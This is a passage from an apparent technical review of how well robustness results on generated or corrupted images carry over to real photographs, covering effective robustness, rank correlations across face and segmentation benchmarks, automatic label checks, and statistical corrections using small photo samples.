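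On this evidence, extra nuisances probably explain part of the difference, but mild weather is the more likely reason for the flat curve at low scales. To test this, people could rate the severity of the weather in both sets without knowing which images are real, and the tester could compare accuracy drops at equal ratings. A fixed camera could also photograph the same parked cars on clear and snowy days, so that each real snowy image has a clear-weather counterpart.

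Dünkel and colleagues offer two other signs of realism. They show that real weather photographs have similar-looking neighbours among the generated ones, but the closest matches for a couple of examples are weak evidence about the average image. They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mixture of ImageNet photographs and their generated images. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by two points, so the generated images evidently contain useful information about real renditions. This result supports the style shifts more than the weather shifts, and it doesn't show that the accuracy drops on generated images are the right size.

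### Limits of the graded design

Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always attribute a failure to the intended shift. CLIP, whose text encoder guides the generator, was trained on captioned pictures in which some things tend to appear together. If most of its snowy pictures of dogs showed huskies, for example, a snow adapter might make a collie look slightly more like a husky. Comparing the image with its unshifted version wouldn't reveal this, because the resemblance to a husky would increase along with the snow.

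They also warn that the difference between real and generated images may bias the results. Pairing removes that bias from the accuracy drop only if the bias is the same at every adapter scale. It may not be, because a stronger adapter may move an image further from anything the generator learned from photographs. Any accuracy lost this way would look like greater sensitivity to snow.

The scale has no physical unit. Dünkel and colleagues found that raising it by 0.5 brought an image closer to the description of the shift, as measured by CLIP, in 73% of cases. Because each class and shift has its own adapter, scale 2 may produce light snow on one object and a blizzard around another. A tester can compare two models at the same scale, since both are tested on the same images. But a larger drop in accuracy for fog than for rain at scale 2 doesn't show that fog is harder, because the fog adapter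 may be stronger.

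## When a result on synthetic data carries over to photographs

CNS-Bench compared its generated images with photographs of real weather using one ResNet-50. One model is enough to show that accuracy differs between the two, but people mostly use a benchmark to choose between classifiers, so they need to know whether the models that do well on generated images also do well on photographs. Running many models on both and measuring how closely the results agree would test this directly.

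### Effective robustness

Two tests can agree about which models are best simply because better models tend to do better on everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated robustness from general accuracy with a measure they called effective robustness:

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on ordinary test images and acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted ones. β(acc₁) is the accuracy on shifted images expected of a standard model with the same acc₁. To find β, Taori and colleagues converted the accuracies of standard ImageNet models to log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and fitted a straight line.

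They give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose, as an invented baseline, that the shift halves a standard model's odds of being right. A standard model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 66.7%. One with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which become 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. Subtracting these baselines from the two models' shifted accuracies gives an effective robustness of 75 − 66.7 = 8.3 points for the first and 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points for the second. The second model still gets slightly more of the shifted images right.

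High effective robustness doesn't make a model useful if its training lowered accuracy on both the standard and shifted test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a training method changes accuracy on the shifted set. In a test of whether classifiers stay correct across similar video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50s on the shifted set by an average of 8.5 points.

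### Corruptions as a guide to real shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. These included 38 kinds of corruption, such as JPEG compression, and seven natural shifts, which use unmodified pictures. Two of the natural shifts were ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the ImageNet validation set. Among standard models, accuracy on the original validation set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

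They then looked at models with special training or extra data. Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounted for roughly 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation between models in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05.

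A weak correlation is less surprising for ImageNetV2 than it would be for blurry or badly lit photographs, because ImageNetV2 was not designed to contain image damage. There was also little variation to predict, since even the best model trained on extra data only reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions for the other natural shifts, with some exceptions. For example, DeepAugment with AugMix, which distorts training images, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. These results are also old, since all the models predate CLIP.

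Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion for semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. They tested models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, on its validation images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions applied at the middle severity. They compared the results with those on ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. Their main score was mean intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions for a class overlap, divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over classes.

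| Algorithmic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

With two other measures of accuracy, the overall correlations ranged from about 0.69 to 0.86. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to photograph such conditions. The average correlation supports this for a rough comparison of models, but the results for fog and night do not. Agnihotri and colleagues list about 26 combinations of network design and backbone for Cityscapes. With that many independent models, the 95% confidence interval for the fog correlation would run from about −0.04 to 0.65, and the interval for snow from 0.72 to 0.94.

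The snow result also suggests that a test image doesn't have to look realistic to be useful. Agnihotri and colleagues note that their artificial snow looks different from real snow to a person, yet it gave the highest correlation in the table.

The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, while Taori and colleagues first subtracted the score predicted from ordinary accuracy. Suppose scores on two tests each correlate at 0.9 with ordinary accuracy and are otherwise unrelated. The scores would then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other, but the correlation in effective robustness would be zero. The segmentation models range from a 2015 design to ones from 2023, so they probably differ a lot in general quality. General quality can't be the whole explanation, though, or fog would have a high correlation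 too.

The tasks also differ. ACDC contains weather that some of the corruptions imitate, on streets like those in the training images, whereas ImageNetV2 images are not damaged in any particular way. Subtracting the score expected from each segmentation model's clean accuracy would show how much of the 0.759 remains.

Both studies applied corruptions to photographs and did not test generated images. These corruptions leave the object, the composition and the original label in place. A diffusion model may change all three when it adds snow, so a high correlation for algorithmic snow can't show that snow from Stable Diffusion is a valid test.

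### Rankings on generated faces

Face recognition offers a direct test of whether models rank the same on generated images as on photographs. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on seven real datasets and 12 synthetic ones, six made by methods that use diffusion and six by GANs. The models had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person, and each synthetic test had 3,000 matching pairs and 3,000 non-matching ones.

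To compare rankings, Borsukiewicz and colleagues used Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The table shows the average correlation with the real datasets over four measures of error. It also gives the range of FIDs against five real datasets, which they computed with a face recognition network in place of Inception-v3.

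| Synthetic dataset | Method | Average rank correlation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | Diffusion and 3D model | 0.87 | 32–64 |
| Vec2Face | GAN | 0.87 | 52–92 |
| DCFace | Diffusion | 0.77 | 37–68 |
| CemiFace | Diffusion | 0.65 | 26–58 |
| SynFace | GAN | 0.61 | 125–197 |
| IDiff-Face | Diffusion | 0.59 | 57–89 |
| SynMulti-PIE | GAN | 0.03 | 122–182 |
| ControlFace10k | Diffusion | −0.52 | 230–352 |

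The best two synthetic datasets agree with the real ones about as well as the real ones agree with each other. On the strictest measure of error, each real dataset's average correlation with the other real datasets was between 0.58 and 0.78, and MorphFace's was 0.79. ControlFace10k, however, tends to rank the models in the wrong order. It was designed for evaluation, but the faces of its different identities look too much alike.

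Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that a low FID is necessary for a good benchmark but not sufficient. CemiFace supports the second claim, since it has the lowest FIDs in the table but only a moderate rank correlation. The first claim is less certain, because SynFace has much higher FIDs than IDiff-Face and ranks the models slightly better.

Recognising a face is a different task from recognising a bench, and this study measured performance with no added corruption or shift. Seven of the 24 models were also trained on synthetic faces, some made by the same methods as the test sets, which may have given those models an advantage. A broader problem is that Borsukiewicz and colleagues needed the real datasets to find out which synthetic ones worked. Someone with only the 12 synthetic datasets would have had no reliable way to choose MorphFace over ControlFace10k.

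### Accuracy and order can fail separately

A test set can give the wrong accuracy for every model and still rank the models correctly. MorphFace comes close to doing this on the strictest measure, the share of matching pairs a model rejects when its threshold is high enough to rule out false matches. Its values differed from those on the real datasets by an average of 24 points, but its rank correlation was 0.79.

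The opposite can also happen, as the following invented example shows.

| Model | Photographs (%) | Easy generated set (%) | Uneven generated set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 89 | 70 |
| B | 71 | 87 | 69 |
| C | 70 | 86 | 72 |
| D | 69 | 85 | 71 |
| Average error (points) | – | 16.25 | 2 |
| Rank correlation | – | 1.0 | −0.6 |

The easy set overstates every model's accuracy by 16 or 17 points but keeps the models in the correct order. The uneven set gets the average accuracy right, but it overstates C and D by two points and understates A and B by two points. The models are so close that these errors put C and D ahead of A and B. Marwood and colleagues found a much larger effect of this kind when CLIP overtook ResNet-RS-152 on generated images.

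*Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) compared real and generated images in the features of three vision-language models, along a direction defined by two sentences, one describing a real image and one a generated image. The averages for real and generated images were 0.3 standard deviations apart in CLIP, 2.1 in PE-Core and 2.4 in MoE-ViE. Classifiers built on these networks may therefore respond differently to the same generated image. They may also not use that direction when they choose a class, so the result shows only that the risk of a classifier reacting to an image being generated differs between networks.

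A test that is too easy can also rank models badly, because their scores end up close together. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports that accuracy hardly varied between language models on one overly easy benchmark of generated written questions, and that the benchmark's rank correlation with the human-written one was 0.753. Generated images that show one large, well-lit object may have the same problem.

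The figures from Adamkiewicz and colleagues, who trained thirteen networks, each on images from one generator, show a more extreme case. The rank correlation between a network's accuracy on new images from its generator and its accuracy on photographs works out at about −0.77. The network trained on SDXL Turbo images had the highest accuracy on its own generator's images, 99.2%, but the second-lowest on photographs, 10.3%. Each network had a different generated test set, so this isn't a fair benchmark of all thirteen, but it shows how badly a developer could choose by testing each network only on images like those it was trained on.

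### Automatic checks of the test images

These comparisons mean little if the images have the wrong labels. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* uses three large pretrained models, including CLIP, to check labels while a generator alters a photograph. At each step, the generator changes the image to make the tested classifier more likely to be wrong, and the three models vote on whether the image still shows the original class. The process stops when an image fails the vote or after 50 steps, and the last image that passed goes into the test. If the first altered image fails, the original photograph is used.

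The score is accuracy on the resulting images divided by accuracy on the original photographs. A ResNet-50 fell from 76.3% to 30.6%, for a score of 40%. ConvNeXt scored 55% and Swin 67%, although ConvNeXt was slightly more accurate on the original photographs. In the text-guided edits by Mofayezi and Medghalchi, however, ConvNeXt-B was more accurate than Swin-B on all four kinds of edit listed earlier. The two tests may have used different versions of the networks, and the first test tailors its images to each classifier's weaknesses. Still, two tests that both alter photographs with a generator can give different robustness rankings for the same designs.

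The main experiments used VQGAN, which isn't a diffusion model. The paper repeated part of the test with five generators, including two diffusion models, and reports consistent results. The three most robust of the seven networks kept their order, but the other four, which scored within about 3.1 points of each other, changed places. The plain ResNet-50 ranked second among those four for one diffusion model and last for the other. Consistent results across generators also can't show that the results would hold for photographs, because the generators may share the same faults.

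Having several models vote on a label reduces mistakes only if the models make different ones. If three models each accept a bad image 10% of the time, independently, a majority accepts it 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%. The paper defends its use of pretrained models with a proof that pooling many datasets gives a less variable estimate than using one. But the proof assumes each dataset's bias is an independent random error that averages zero. Models that learned from similar web pictures probably share some biases, which pooling doesn't remove.

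The wording of an automatic check can also affect its result. *REAL* (2025) compared GPT-4o's judgements of 300 generated images with those of Mechanical Turk workers. Asking GPT-4o a structured series of questions raised the rank correlation with the workers' judgements by 37.1%, compared with asking it directly for a score with the same background information. A tester should therefore validate the exact questions on a human-labelled sample, even when a strong model answers them.

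In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) show what can happen when a tool only tries to cause errors. They compared four programs that create difficult test images, none of them based on diffusion. For ImageNet, they started from 1,000 photographs that an EfficientNet-B3 classified correctly. The table gives the share of these photographs for which each program found at least one altered version that the network misclassified. It also gives LPIPS, which measures how different the altered image looks from the original (lower means more similar).

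| Program | Photographs that led to an error (%) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 34.0 | 0.22 |
| AdvGAN | 32.0 | 0.30 |
| DeepFault | 42.6 | 0.44 |
| SinVAD | 100.0 | 0.94 |

SinVAD had a perfect success rate because it produced invalid images, some of them completely black. Mzoughi and colleagues report that programs that caused more errors generally made less natural images. On handwritten digits, however, AdvGAN caused the most errors (99.1%) and its images stayed closest to the originals, so causing more errors doesn't always mean making less natural images.

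LPIPS would also be a poor check for nuisance shifts. A bus in heavy snow should look very different from the same bus in sunshine, though its class is the same, while a small change to a road sign can alter its class, so a tester who wants valid labels has to check the class itself.

### Correcting an estimate with a few photographs

Testers can sometimes use a small set of labelled photographs to correct the accuracy measured on a large generated set. Suppose a tester has 10,000 generated images of snowy scenes and 200 real photographs of them with checked labels. The classifier labels 140 of the photographs correctly, so its estimated accuracy on real snowy scenes is 70%, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points.

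Comparing a classifier's overall accuracy on photographs and generated images can't improve the estimate for photographs. If it scores 70% on the photographs and 80% on the generated images, subtracting the ten-point gap from 80% just gives 70% again. The generated images improve the estimate only if they contain information about which photographs are difficult.

One way to get this information is to generate a counterpart for each photograph from a description of it. The tester can then use

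corrected accuracy = G + (P − Q)

where G is accuracy on the large generated set, P is accuracy on the photographs and Q is accuracy on their counterparts. The counterparts and the large set must come from the same generator, with the same mix of classes and scenes.

In this invented example, the classifier recognises 164 of the 200 counterparts, or 82%, so the corrected accuracy is 80 + (70 − 82) = 68%. If the classifier recognises only the counterpart in 28 pairs and only the photograph in 4, the variance of the difference within pairs is 32/200 − 0.12² = 0.146. Dividing this by 200, adding the small variance of G and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. The generated images improve precision about as much as 80 extra photographs would.

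If the results on photographs and counterparts were unrelated, the standard error would rise to about 4.2 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the generated images. Giving the generated results less weight reduces this risk. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) applies a related idea to prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to include the right one with a chosen probability. Its ImageNet experiments used 2,000 images per class generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and another 2,000 per class generated with FLUX.

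A tester with many models can instead estimate the correction on some of them and apply it to the rest. In the table of models A to D, the easy set overstates the accuracy of A and B by an average of 16.5 points. Subtracting this from the other two scores gives 69.5% for C and 68.5% for D, each within half a point of the true accuracy. The method fails on the uneven set, where A and B score two points too low. The tester would add two points to C and D and get 74% and 73%, but the true figures are 70% and 69%. A correction estimated on ImageNet-trained networks could fail in the same way if applied to CLIP.

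The photographs must also represent the conditions the tester cares about. A sample of cars in light snow can't correct an estimate for heavy fog, and the low correlation for fog in the segmentation study suggests that results for one kind of weather may not hold for another. A few ordinary photographs also can't correct a score on ImageNet-D, because selecting images that models misclassify lowers accuracy by itself. Estimates for rare conditions are the hardest to correct because real photographs of them are scarce, as they were for fog in the CNS-Bench comparison.
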